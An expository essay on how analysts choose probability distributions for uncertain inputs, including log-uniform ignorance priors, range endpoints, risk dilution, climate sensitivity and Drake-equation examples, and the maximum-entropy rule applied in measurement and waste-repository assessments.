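A quantity can be redescribed in ways other than changing its unit, and these can impose conflicting requirements. Van Fraassen reports a counterexample by Peter Milne, in which a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. A log-uniform distribution for water's share of the total gives a 27 percent probability that at least half the liquid is water. A log-uniform distribution for the ratio of wine to water gives 50 percent. Both quantities are positive, and the rule could seem natural for either. Jaynes conceded that he did not see how to apply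 his method unambiguously to such mixtures. He suggested that these problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

Norton shows that the conflict is general. Suppose we know only that *x* lies between 0 and 1. The problem looks the same if we relabel *x* as 1 − *x*, so the probability that *x* is below 0.2 must equal the probability that it is above 0.8. The problem also looks the same if we relabel *x* as 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²), which also runs from 0 to 1 and returns the original number when applied twice. This relabelling maps values below 0.2 to values above 0.4, so the probability that *x* is below 0.2 must also equal the probability that it is above 0.4. The probabilities of *x* being above 0.4 and above 0.8 are therefore equal, so the interval between 0.4 and 0.8 has zero probability. Norton proves that enough requirements of this kind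 force every interval to have zero probability.

Probably nobody would choose such a contrived relabelling, but rejecting it takes some knowledge of which descriptions of *x* are natural. Jaynes also thought that "complete ignorance" was too vague to determine a distribution until somebody specified which transformations leave the problem unchanged. A change of time unit is a sensible candidate for an event rate, but the choice is much less clear for a share of a mixture or the probability that a complicated system fails.

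Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He proposes instead that a completely ignorant person gives the same degree of belief to every claim that could be either true or false, so "A or B" gets no more than "A" alone. This avoids the contradictions, but a Monte Carlo program cannot draw random values from such degrees of belief. An analyst who accepts Norton's view can pass ranges through the model, as Helton and colleagues did with their dike, but will get only a range of outputs.

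### The missing endpoints

An analyst who accepts the derivation still lacks an input distribution. Without endpoints, the density 1/*x* integrates to infinity, so it is improper and a computer cannot sample from it.

In Bayesian statistics, data can solve this problem. If an analyst starts with 1/λ for an accident rate and observes at least one accident over a known period, the updated distribution has a finite total. But if there are no accidents, which is likely when accidents are rare, the total stays infinite however long the record is, because the data cannot exclude rates arbitrarily close to zero.

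A model that only runs from inputs to outputs has no such data, so the analyst must cut the density off at both ends. The argument about units cannot determine where, since any specific endpoint is a statement about size, and the endpoints can greatly affect the result. Jaynes saw 1/*x* as a baseline to be combined with real information through the method of maximum entropy, and did not claim that it described any realistic state of knowledge.

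### Reporting a belief instead

Subjectivists, such as the statistician Leonard Savage, use a distribution to represent what a particular person believes, not to represent ignorance, and they accept that two reasonable people can draw different beliefs from the same evidence. Jaynes thought such personal beliefs belonged in psychology, not applied statistics, because an analysis should depend on the facts and not on who carries it out. He did accept a competent engineer's judgment of a machine's reliability when it rests on calculations of stress and wear. He and the subjectivists disagree about what to do once the analyst has taken all such evidence into account.

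The subjectivist approach has the advantage of relying on questions that people can answer. For example, an engineer can say whether they would rather bet, for the same prize, that the yearly accident probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 or that it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Under the log-uniform distribution, these bets are equally good. If the engineer clearly prefers one, the log-uniform does not describe their beliefs, even if the argument about units supports it.

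People may have no settled beliefs about a parameter that could span four orders of magnitude, and their answers may change with the wording of the question. A regulator also has reason to worry if a plant's estimated safety depends on which engineer was asked. A rule that everyone must follow would at least make different plants comparable, and the log-uniform distribution is a reasonable candidate for quantities such as rates. But the regulator would be adopting it as a convention, and should not present the resulting probabilities as established by ignorance alone.

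## How the endpoints of a range drive the result

So far, we have assumed that the $10 billion accident has a yearly probability between 1 in a million and 1 in a hundred. One analyst chose both endpoints by judgment, and other analysts might choose different ones.

### Moving the floor and the ceiling

Suppose a second analyst thinks a floor of 1 in a million is overconfident and lowers it to 1 in a trillion. The median falls a thousandfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, but the mean falls by only a factor of 2.5. A third analyst keeps the original floor and raises the ceiling from 0.01 to 0.1. The median roughly triples, and the mean rises eightfold.

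| Log-uniform range | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 25% | $10.9 million |
| 10⁻¹² to 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 0.00043 | 10% | $4.3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 | 0.00032 | 0.0087 | 40% | $86.9 million |
| 10⁻¹² to 0.1 | 0.00000032 | 0.0039 | 18% | $39.5 million |

The formulas for the log-uniform distribution explain the pattern. The median is the square root of the product of the floor and the ceiling, so changing either endpoint by a factor of 100 changes the median by a factor of 10. When the range is wide, the mean is approximately the ceiling divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to the floor, so the floor affects the mean only through that logarithm. The analyst would have to lower the floor to about 10⁻⁴⁵ to bring the expected loss down to $1 million without changing the ceiling.

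As a rough rule, the floor of a range mainly affects the median, while the ceiling affects both the median and the mean. Equal changes in the floor and the ceiling move the median by the same amount. Under a uniform distribution, a floor far below the ceiling has little effect on either the median or the mean, and raising the ceiling tenfold makes both about ten times larger.

Lowering the range's lower endpoint, however far, would not persuade the plant's owners to buy the $20 million safety system, but raising the upper endpoint by a factor of ten makes it look like a bargain.

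### Risk dilution

The second analyst lowered the floor out of caution, to acknowledge that the accident probability was more uncertain than the first analyst had claimed. But this cut the expected loss by more than half and lowered the chance that the yearly probability exceeds 1 in a thousand from 25 to 10 percent. When widening an input distribution lowers the computed risk, the effect is called risk dilution. It happens because the total probability is always 1, so any probability the analyst gives to new, harmless values must come from the old ones, including the dangerous ones.

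Risk dilution can also occur without a lower floor, when the harm depends on the parameter falling in a particular band. For example, a buried waste tank will leak once and poison a village well for a year. If engineers think the leak is equally likely in each of the next 100 years, the chance that the well is poisoned in any given year is 1 percent. If they know less about the tank and spread the probability evenly over 10,000 years, the chance is 0.01 percent, so the yearly risk looks a hundred times smaller because the engineers know less. This would mislead a regulator who sets a limit on yearly risk, but not one who counts total harm, because the expected number of poisoned years is still one.

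Dilution can also affect published limits, as Hergt and colleagues warn in their study of the tensor-to-scalar ratio, for which the satellite data give only an upper limit. With a log-uniform prior, lowering the floor lowers the 95 percent upper limit. In their simplified version of the data, the likelihood falls off exponentially from zero, with a mean of 0.06. A floor of 10⁻⁵ then gives an upper limit of about 0.039, and a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ gives about 0.016. The second limit looks more than twice as strict, though the data are the same. They suggest reporting the value at which the distribution has dropped to a fixed fraction of its plateau, which is near 0.06 for every prior they tried.

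A lower computed risk can be correct. If the second analyst really believes that accident probabilities near 10⁻¹² are as plausible as those near 10⁻³, then $4.3 million is the right expected loss given that belief. But it is a mistake to widen a range as a safety margin, without believing the added values are plausible, and then treat the result as a cautious estimate.

### Nothing beyond the endpoint

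A range can also be too narrow. A bounded distribution assigns zero probability to every value outside its range, which is a much stronger claim than most analysts mean to make when they enter a "highest plausible value".

Suppose the first analyst assigns a 5 percent chance to accident probabilities above the ceiling of 1 in a hundred, spread log-uniformly between 0.01 and 0.1. The expected loss rises from $10.9 million to about $30 million a year, enough to justify the safety system. Assigning that 5 percent to values between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ instead would lower the expected loss only slightly, to $10.3 million, so the upper endpoint needs more care than the lower one.

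New evidence can't raise a prior probability of zero, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the data. If the plant had five accidents in its first twenty years, the updated distribution would pile up just below the upper endpoint of 1 in 100. This is a useful warning that the endpoint is wrong, but it can't appear in a model that isn't updated with data.

### Climate sensitivity

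Climate scientists have argued over estimates of climate sensitivity, where the upper limit of the input range determined much of the result even though data were available. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the average global temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A well-known 1979 report described values outside 1.5 to 4.5°C as unlikely. By the mid-2000s, many statistical studies gave values above 6°C a probability of more than 5 percent.

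Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (2006), blamed the choice of prior for the high probabilities given to high climate sensitivity. Researchers had often used a uniform prior because they thought it represented ignorance and because they wanted to avoid counting the same data twice, once in the prior and once in the analysis. But a uniform prior from 0 to 10°C gives a 40 percent probability to a sensitivity above 6°C before anyone looks at the data, and raising the upper endpoint to 20°C increases that probability to 70 percent.

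Satellite measurements don't correct this, because they measure something closer to the inverse of sensitivity, which is how much extra energy the Earth sends into space for each degree of warming. Sensitivity is 3.7 divided by this feedback. A sensitivity of 20°C corresponds to a feedback of 0.185, and 50°C to 0.074. A measurement with realistic errors can't tell these apart, and it can't quite exclude a feedback of zero, which corresponds to infinite sensitivity. The likelihood, which is the probability of the data at each possible sensitivity, therefore levels off above zero, so each degree that the analyst adds to the top of the range adds more probability there.

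Annan and Hargreaves applied uniform priors with ceilings of 10, 20 and 50°C to one satellite data set and got remarkably different results. The table below repeats the exercise with illustrative numbers, a measured feedback of 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7:

| Uniform prior | Chance above 6°C before the data | Chance above 6°C after the data | 95th percentile after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
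| 0 to 10°C | 40% | 7% | 7°C |
| 0 to 20°C | 70% | 14% | 12°C |
| 0 to 50°C | 88% | 23% | 34°C |

The data greatly reduce the probability of high sensitivity in every row, but the choice of ceiling still changes the chance of exceeding 6°C by a factor of three. It matters even more for the 95th percentile, which a cautious planner might well use.

An alternative prior based on a survey of climate experts, combined with the satellite data, gave a 90 percent range of 1.2 to 3.6°C for climate sensitivity. Another prior, meant to answer the objection that experts might be too confident, had deliberately exaggerated tails, with a 15 percent probability of values above 6°C and 5 percent above 10°C. This widened the range only to 1.3 to 4.2°C. A test with imaginary data pointing to a sensitivity of about 9°C showed that this prior could still produce an alarming result, with a range of 6.4 to 14.3°C.

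The experts had seen the recent warming, so their opinions might already have included some of the evidence. Annan and Hargreaves reply that the satellite analysis came out more than ten years after the survey. That seems a good answer for this data set, but the experts could still have been wrong. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combined several kinds of evidence and gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. This assessment has no tail stretching to 10°C, but its best estimate is higher than the 2.5°C that Annan and Hargreaves favoured, and its range includes values above 4.5°C, which they thought very unlikely.

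### Endpoints and the comparison of theories

Endpoints can also affect which of two theories the data seem to support, because a Bayesian comparison scores each theory by how well it predicts the data, averaged over its prior.

NANOGrav, which times signals from spinning stars called pulsars, has found signs of a faint background of gravitational waves. *Does NANOGrav observe a dark sector phase transition?* (2023) compares pairs of enormous black holes with an abrupt change in some hidden form of matter in the early universe as explanations. The strength of the black-hole signal had a log-uniform prior with a floor of 10⁻¹⁸, but the data favoured values between 10⁻¹⁵ and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The paper calculates that raising the floor to 10⁻¹⁵ would increase support for the black-hole explanation about fourfold. One would expect this from shrinking the range from four factors of ten to one,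 because the values that fit well would then have four times as much weight in the average that measures support.

The floor does not always matter this much. When Hergt and colleagues lowered the floor for the tensor-to-scalar ratio from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, the odds against the theory that includes it moved only from about 2 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. Tiny ratios fit the satellite data as well as a ratio of zero, so including more of them does not count against the theory. For the pulsars, a very weak black-hole signal would not explain the data, so lowering the floor by another factor of ten does count against the black-hole theory.

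Changing the upper limit of a range can produce much larger reversals. *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) examines the evidence for a cosmological constant, a form of energy that speeds up the expansion of the universe. With a modest range of possible values for the constant, the odds against it being zero are about 10⁴² to 1. With a vastly wider range, the comparison strongly favours zero, even though the best-fitting value is about 14 standard deviations from zero.

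When the odds between two explanations are closer, a small change to a prior range can remove the preference for one of them. *Dynamic or Systematic?* (2025) tests whether an error in the measured brightness of some supernovae could explain apparent changes in dark energy. For one supernova survey alone, the odds slightly favoured such an error, but a prior range 2.14 times as wide would have made them even. With a second kind of data added, the range would have had to be about 63 times as wide. The second result is more secure, because a researcher could reasonably have chosen a range twice as wide but probably not one 63 times as wide.

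### How readily life begins

Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet became habitable, and many scientists have taken this as evidence that life starts easily. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) tested this argument by treating the origin of life as a random event with an unknown rate per billion years.

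Estimates of how readily life begins, based on its early start on Earth, have to allow for a selection effect. Intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, so they can only find themselves on planets where life began early enough. In one scenario, life began within 0.2 billion years of the Earth becoming habitable, and it had to begin within 3 billion years for intelligent observers to exist by now. If life is very rare but did begin in those 3 billion years, it was equally likely to do so at any time, so the chance of such an early start is 0.2/3, or 1 in 15. If life starts very readily, an early start is nearly certain. The early start is therefore at most 15 times as likely under a high rate as under a very low one. In a more conservative scenario, it is only 1.1 times as likely.

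They combined this evidence with three priors: uniform in the rate, uniform in the average waiting time, and log-uniform in the rate. All three had a ceiling of 1,000 events per billion years. For the last two, they tried floors of 10⁻³, 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²² events per billion years. The 10⁻²² floor corresponds roughly to life arising once in the observable universe, and the 10⁻¹¹ floor to once in our galaxy.

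A uniform prior on the rate gave a high rate, a uniform prior on the waiting time gave a low one, and the data made almost no difference to either. Spiegel and Turner argue that an earlier study concluded that life is common because of a hidden uniform prior. They preferred the log-uniform prior, which did respond to the data. With the highest of the three lower limits on the rate, it left about a 12 percent chance that the rate is below 1 per billion years. Each extra factor of ten at the bottom of the range adds the same small amount of probability, so the other two limits raise that chance to about 25 percent and nearly 40 percent.

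The rule that changing the floor moves the median can fail once there are data. In the scenario with the strongest evidence, where the ratio was 300 to 1, the median hardly moved as the floor fell, because the data had concentrated most of the probability near the top of the range. But the lower end of the 95 percent interval fell without limit. A change of floor could therefore undermine a claim that the rate is almost certainly above some value, even when the rate is still probably high.

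Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, revisited the problem with a prior calculated by formal rules. He found that the earliest microfossils make a rapid process at least 2.8 times as likely as a slow one. This is well short of the factor of ten that Spiegel and Turner treat as the threshold for a strong preference.

### An empty galaxy

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of stars around which life might have arisen and the lack of any sign of other civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using single best guesses for extremely uncertain quantities.

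The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine unknown probabilities, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of intelligent life at a given star. If each is set to its midpoint of 0.1, that chance is 1 in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the nine values are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because several of the draws may be small at once.

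They then applied the same method to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

| Factor | Input distribution |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of those on which life begins | Calculated from a lognormal rate |
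| Share of those that develop intelligence | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of those that become detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

The last ceiling is there because the galaxy is too young for longer lifetimes to increase the number of civilizations we see now, even if a civilization could survive for 100 billion years.

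The result has a mean of 27 million civilizations but a median of 0.32. The expected number in the galaxy has a 52 percent chance of being below 1, and a 38 percent chance of being so low that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

Most of this comes from the rate at which life begins. The distribution for that rate has no endpoints, but its width affects the result as endpoints would. The median is one event per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. According to Sandberg and colleagues, raising the median by ten orders of magnitude has only a minor effect. Narrowing the distribution has a much larger one. With their other inputs unchanged, cutting the standard deviation to 10 orders of magnitude would reduce the 38 percent to roughly 10 percent, and cutting it to 5 would reduce it to about 1 percent.

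The paper gives reasons for such a large width. For example, estimates of how much of a planet's surface could host the necessary chemistry differ by 20 orders of magnitude, and in some models of how complex molecules form, the rate falls exponentially with the size of the molecule. These are good reasons to reject a narrow distribution, but they don't show that the width should be 50 rather than 20. A second method, which recombined published estimates of each factor, gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The claim that an empty galaxy should not surprise us therefore looks fairly secure, but the figure for the observable universe looks much less secure.

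In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) reran the model and got 48 and 26 percent instead of 52 and 38, which they consider reasonable agreement. The width of their distribution alone may explain the gap. If their standard deviation of 50 is in units of the natural logarithm, it equals about 22 orders of magnitude, and one would expect a gap of about this size.

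Their main criticism is that the model leaves out a known civilization, ours. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of even one arising would be below 5 percent, so they exclude all such values. This lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26 to 2.4 percent, but lowers the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 48 to 32 percent.

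This new floor depends on a disputed argument. The physicist Brandon Carter held that we can learn nothing from our existence about how often life arises, because we could not have observed anything else. Baak and Snoek follow Daniel Whitmire, who replies that we should ask how probable the evidence was before it occurred. For example, someone who sees a coin land heads many times can still suspect that the coin is biased, even though the results are now certain. But if the universe is infinite, or vastly larger than the part we can see, somebody would exist somewhere even if life were extremely rare, so it is less clear that our existence should count as evidence against low rates.

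### A second logarithm

Lacki and the physicist Max Tegmark approached the same question without estimating the individual factors. Tegmark gave equal weight to each order of magnitude of the chance that intelligence arises on a planet. The observable universe has roughly 10²¹ suitable planets, so it probably contains other intelligent life only if that chance is above about 10⁻²¹. Nothing prevents the chance from being lower, so most of the probability lies below 10⁻²¹, and we are probably alone.

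Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, objects that the lack of a lower bound leads to absurd confidence. To avoid this, he starts from the number of conditions that must hold before intelligence can evolve. If each independently has a 1/2 chance of holding, ten conditions give a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred give about 10⁻³⁰. He argues that we don't know even the order of magnitude of the number of conditions, so he spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of that number. This makes the prior roughly uniform in the logarithm of the logarithm of the chance of intelligence.

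The prior still needs a floor, which Lacki sets at 1 divided by the number of possible arrangements of some system that matters for life. If that number is *e* to the power *s* and there are *n* planets, the chance that we are not alone is about ln(1 + ln *n*)/ln(1 + *s*). Under an ordinary log-uniform prior, it would be about ln(*n*)/*s*.

| System used for the floor | *s* | Chance of company, log-log prior | Chance of company, log-uniform prior |
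|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 3 × 10¹²² | 1.4% | about 10⁻¹²¹ |
| A planet's biosphere | 10⁴⁸ | 3.5% | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| One organism | 10²⁹ | 5.8% | about 5 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| A genome | 4 × 10⁹ | 18% | about 1 in 100 million |
| The shape of a protein | 150,000 | 33% | about 1 in 3,000 |

The second logarithm makes the result depend far less on the floor and lets evidence change the conclusion. Lacki imagines a survey of 10 billion planets that reports one civilization. With an extremely low floor, someone using the log-uniform prior would dismiss the report even if the chance of a mistake were only 10⁻⁹⁰. Under the log-log prior, the report is convincing as long as the chance of a mistake is well below 1 in 10,000.

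But the result still depends on the floor. Lacki prefers the genome, which gives 18 percent, but the other systems in the table give anything from 1.4 to 33 percent, and counting more than one opportunity per planet for intelligence to arise raises the top figure to 47 percent. He also has to assume that intelligence is no rarer than a random arrangement would be, and to modify the formula near a probability of 1, where a pure log-log prior would put infinite weight. The base of the logarithm also affects the answer slightly, which it doesn't for a log-uniform prior.

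The largest assumption is the choice of scale. Lacki's prior gives 10 to 100 conditions the same probability as 1,000 to 10,000, and he supports this with the same kind of argument from ignorance that others use for the log-uniform. An analyst unsure of the order of magnitude of the logarithm could repeat the argument and take a third logarithm, which would make the floor matter even less and give yet another answer.

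## Maximum entropy: deriving a distribution from stated constraints

Most analysts know a little more about a parameter than what kind of quantity it is, which is all that arguments from ignorance assume. They may have an average from similar machines or an expert's guess at the median. The maximum-entropy rule turns this partial knowledge into a full distribution. The analyst writes each known fact as a constraint, then chooses the most spread-out distribution that meets all the constraints.

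### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a quantity has several possible values with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

A quantity whose value is certain has zero entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and a coin with a 90 percent chance of heads has an entropy of 0.33. For a fixed list of values, entropy is highest when they are all equally likely.

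The entropy formula comes from Claude Shannon's work on information. In *Constructing Probability Distributions of Uncertain Variables*, Tierney (1990) of Sandia National Laboratories interprets entropy as the amount of information someone would still need in order to know the value exactly.

For a continuous parameter with density *f*(*x*), the sum becomes an integral, *H* = −∫ *f*(*x*) ln *f*(*x*) d*x*.

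### The rule and a derivation

The maximum entropy rule, which Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that meet the constraints. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he thought that equal probabilities were the least prejudiced choice in total ignorance, and that someone who knows more should use all of that information and nothing else. It is disputed whether the rule does this.

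Suppose a repair costs $1 million, $2 million or $3 million, and the only record is an average of $1.5 million. Many distributions fit this average, including probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent, with an entropy of 0.69, and 75, 0 and 25 percent, with an entropy of 0.56. Probabilities of about 62, 27 and 12 percent have the highest possible entropy, 0.90. This distribution gives all three costs some probability, and each extra million dollars multiplies the probability by 0.43.

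The same pattern appears when an analyst knows only that a continuous parameter *x* is positive and has a mean of *m*:

1. The density must satisfy two constraints, ∫ *f* d*x* = 1 and ∫ *x f* d*x* = *m*.
2. Lagrange's method combines the entropy with the constraints, each multiplied by an unknown constant. The analyst looks for the *f* that maximizes −∫ *f* ln *f* d*x* − α(∫ *f* d*x* − 1) − λ(∫ *x f* d*x* − *m*).
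3. At the maximum, a tiny change in the height of *f* at any point makes no difference to this expression. Taking the derivative with respect to *f*(*x*) gives −ln *f*(*x*) − 1 − α − λ*x* = 0.
4. Therefore *f*(*x*) = *C*e^(−λ*x*), where *C* is a constant.
5. The total probability is 1 only if *C* = λ, and the mean is then 1/λ. So λ = 1/*m*, and *f*(*x*) = e^(−*x*/*m*)/*m*.

If a parameter cannot be negative and only its mean is known, its maximum entropy distribution is the exponential. The density is highest at zero and falls by the same proportion over each step of equal size.

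The method works for any constraint that fixes the average of some function of *x*. That function, multiplied by a constant, is added to the exponent in step 4. Fixing the mean and the variance adds terms in *x* and *x*², which produces the normal distribution.

| What the analyst knows | Distribution with the greatest entropy |
|---|---|
| Lower and upper bounds | Uniform |
| Positive, with a known mean | Exponential |
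| Mean and variance | Normal |
| Mean and variance of the logarithm | Lognormal |
| Bounds and mean | Exponential, cut off at the bounds |
| Bounds, mean and variance | Usually a normal, cut off at the bounds |
| Bounds and some quantiles | Stepped uniform |

The lognormal is the normal row applied to ln *x*. In a stepped uniform, the density is flat between neighbouring quantiles and jumps at each quantile. The quantiles fix the probability of each interval but not how it is distributed within the interval, so maximum entropy spreads it evenly.

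Some constraints are too weak for maximum entropy to produce a distribution. If the analyst knows only that a parameter is positive, a uniform distribution can always be made wider, which increases its entropy, so there is no maximum.

Published versions of this table can also be wrong. *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models* (Mishra, 2002) reproduces a textbook version that gives a triangular distribution for a known minimum, maximum and mode. But a known mode hardly constrains the entropy, because adding a tiny bump to a uniform distribution at the mode lowers the entropy only slightly. The table also gives a beta distribution for a known range, mean and standard deviation, but the derivation leads to the truncated normal that Tierney reports.

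### The reference measure

The first row of the table seems to favor uniform over log-uniform ranges only because the formula for continuous entropy already contains a choice of scale.

To see this, return to the $10 billion accident, whose yearly probability lies between 1 in a million and 1 in a hundred. Divide the range into four cells, find the probability of each cell, and calculate the ordinary discrete entropy. The result depends on how the cells are drawn:

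| | Four cells of equal width | Four cells of a factor of ten each |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the uniform | 1.39 | 0.36 |
| Entropy of the log-uniform | 0.58 | 1.39 |

With cells of equal width, the uniform has the greatest possible entropy. With a cell for each factor of ten, the log-uniform does.

A continuous range has no natural cells, so the analyst has to choose how to divide it. The reference measure, *m*(*x*), describes that choice and is proportional to the number of cells per unit of *x* near each value. As the cells become very small, the quantity to maximize becomes −∫ *f*(*x*) ln(*f*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)) d*x*. The simpler formula without *m* assumes a flat reference measure, meaning cells of equal width.

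If the analyst knows only the bounds, the distribution with the greatest entropy is the reference measure, cut off at the bounds and scaled to a total of 1. A flat measure gives the uniform distribution and an expected loss of $50 million a year, while a measure of 1/*x* gives the log-uniform and $10.9 million a year. The plant's owners cannot use the rule to choose between these distributions, because they have to choose a reference measure before they can apply it. Jaynes knew this and wanted to derive the reference measure from invariance arguments.

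Some constraints remove the problem. If the analyst fixes the mean and variance of the logarithm, both measures give the same lognormal, because switching between them changes the entropy of every candidate by the same amount.

Specifying quantiles reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an expert puts the median accident probability at 1 in 10,000. With a flat measure, the rule spreads half the probability evenly below that value and half evenly above it, so the expected loss is $25.5 million a year. With a 1/*x* measure, the rule gives the original log-uniform distribution, and the expected loss is $10.9 million a year. The $20 million safety system is worth buying only with the flat measure.

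More quantiles help further. Mishra reports geochemist Donald Langmuir's estimates of how strongly sediment near a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain would hold back neptunium, a radioactive element, from flowing groundwater. In millilitres per gram, he gave a minimum of 1, a 10th percentile of 10, a median of 40, a 95th percentile of 100 and a maximum of 1,000. A flat measure between these points gives a mean of about 70, and 1/*x* gives about 58. But low values are more dangerous, because the neptunium then travels faster. The chance of a value below 2 is 1.1 percent with the flat measure and 3.0 percent with 1/*x*. Langmuir's estimates don't show which figure is better, because he gave no quantiles between 1 and 10.

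The reference measure also matters when an analyst uses maximum entropy to fill in only part of a distribution. *Uncertainty characterization of data for probabilistic risk assessment* (1989), from Brookhaven National Laboratory, applies the rule when the analyst has already chosen a lognormal or log-uniform distribution and knows one parameter, such as the mean. For a lognormal with a given mean, a flat measure makes the entropy greatest when the standard deviation of ln *x* is exactly 1. The 95th percentile is then 5.2 times the median, whatever the component or its mean failure rate. With a 1/*x* measure, the entropy keeps growing as the lognormal widens, so the rule gives no answer. The figure of 5.2 therefore depends on the choice of a flat measure and is not evidence of how uncertain failure rates are.

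### A known mean and an unknown tail

An exponential distribution can imply surprising confidence about an accident rate. Suppose an analyst knows only that a yearly rate is positive and has a mean of 0.001. With a flat measure, maximum entropy gives an exponential distribution, under which the chance that the rate exceeds 0.01, ten times the mean, is e^(−10), or about 0.005 percent.

The table compares this with a lognormal that has the same mean and an error factor of 10, so its 95th percentile is ten times its median. The lognormal includes an extra judgment about the width, so the two distributions are based on different information, but a nuclear risk analyst might well use one like it. The last column shows the result of the maximum-entropy rule with a reference measure of 1/*x*, which also needs a lower limit on *x*, here 1 in a million.

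| | Exponential | Lognormal, error factor 10 | Maximum entropy with 1/*x* and a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Median | 0.00069 | 0.00038 | 0.00007 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| Chance of exceeding 0.01 | 0.0045% | 0.95% | 1.9% |

The exponential and the lognormal have similar 95th percentiles, but the lognormal gives about 200 times as much probability to rates above 0.01. Changing the reference measure has a larger effect, a factor of about 400.

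If a $10 billion accident happens at this rate, the expected loss is $10 million a year in every column, because the means are equal. The choice of distribution would therefore not affect a decision based only on expected loss. But if a regulator allows at most a 0.1 percent chance that the rate exceeds 0.01, the plant passes easily under the exponential and fails under the other two distributions.

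### Official use in measurement

*Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2008), also known as JCGM 101, is an official supplement to the international guide on measurement uncertainty. It explains how to choose input distributions and run them through a Monte Carlo calculation. It uses Bayes' theorem for repeated readings and recommends maximum entropy particularly for quantities that nobody has measured directly or repeatedly.

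OIML assigns a uniform distribution to a quantity with known limits, a normal distribution to one with a best estimate and a standard uncertainty, and an exponential distribution to a non-negative quantity with only a best estimate. It uses the flat formula for entropy, which causes little trouble for many laboratory measurements because their limits are close together.

The guide also covers inexact limits. In its example, a certificate gives a voltage as 10.0 volts, give or take 0.1. The 0.1 is presumably rounded, so the true half-width could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. To draw a value, the computer first picks a half-width uniformly from that range, then picks a voltage uniformly within the resulting limits. The density has a flat top and curved sides, a shape the guide calls a curvilinear trapezoid.

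The standard deviation is only slightly larger, at 0.060 volts compared with 0.058 if the limits are exact, but the distribution now puts 9.5 percent of its probability outside the limits on the certificate, where a uniform distribution would put none.

The same procedure has a much larger effect on a range that spans orders of magnitude. If each endpoint of the accident's log-uniform distribution can be wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, with the midpoint kept at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss rises from $10.9 million to $18.6 million a year. Inexact limits therefore deserve much more attention in a risk model than in a voltage calibration. The procedure still requires someone to choose the outermost limits.

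Another of the guide's cases shows that the resulting distribution depends on which variable maximum entropy is applied to. A room's temperature follows a sine wave between 19 and 21 degrees, and nobody knows what point in the cycle it has reached. The guide applies maximum entropy to the position in the cycle, which gives that position a uniform distribution. The temperature then has a U-shaped distribution, because a sine wave changes slowly near its extremes and spends more time there. The temperature has a 29 percent chance of being within 0.1 degrees of one of its limits. Applying maximum entropy directly to the temperature, using only its limits, would give 10 percent.

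There is good reason to prefer the U-shape here, because equal stretches of the cycle take equal time and so we know from the physics which variable to treat as uniform. An analyst with a poorly constrained accident rate usually has no comparable mechanism to rely on. OIML also says that the metrologist who builds the model is ultimately responsible for the quality of the results, and that the reason for choosing a distribution should be recorded.

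### Use in waste and environmental assessment

Tierney used the rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a deep repository in New Mexico for radioactive waste from defense work. Federal standards limited the probability of large releases over the 10,000 years after the site closed. The computer models had about 240 input variables, of which about 60 seemed uncertain enough to need analysis. In an earlier round of simulations, analysts had assigned distributions without a systematic procedure, and reviewers made clear that this was inadequate for testing compliance.

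Under the new procedure, the analysts first looked for site measurements of each variable. If there were more than three, they built the distribution directly from them. If there were none, they asked the responsible scientist to name a distribution. If the scientist could not, or if there were only one to three measurements, the analysts asked for a range and, if possible, some percentiles, a mean and standard deviation, or just a mean. They then used maximum entropy to turn the answers into a distribution. Tierney wanted the distribution's shape to depend on what the scientist knew, without extra assumptions from analysts who knew less about the subject.

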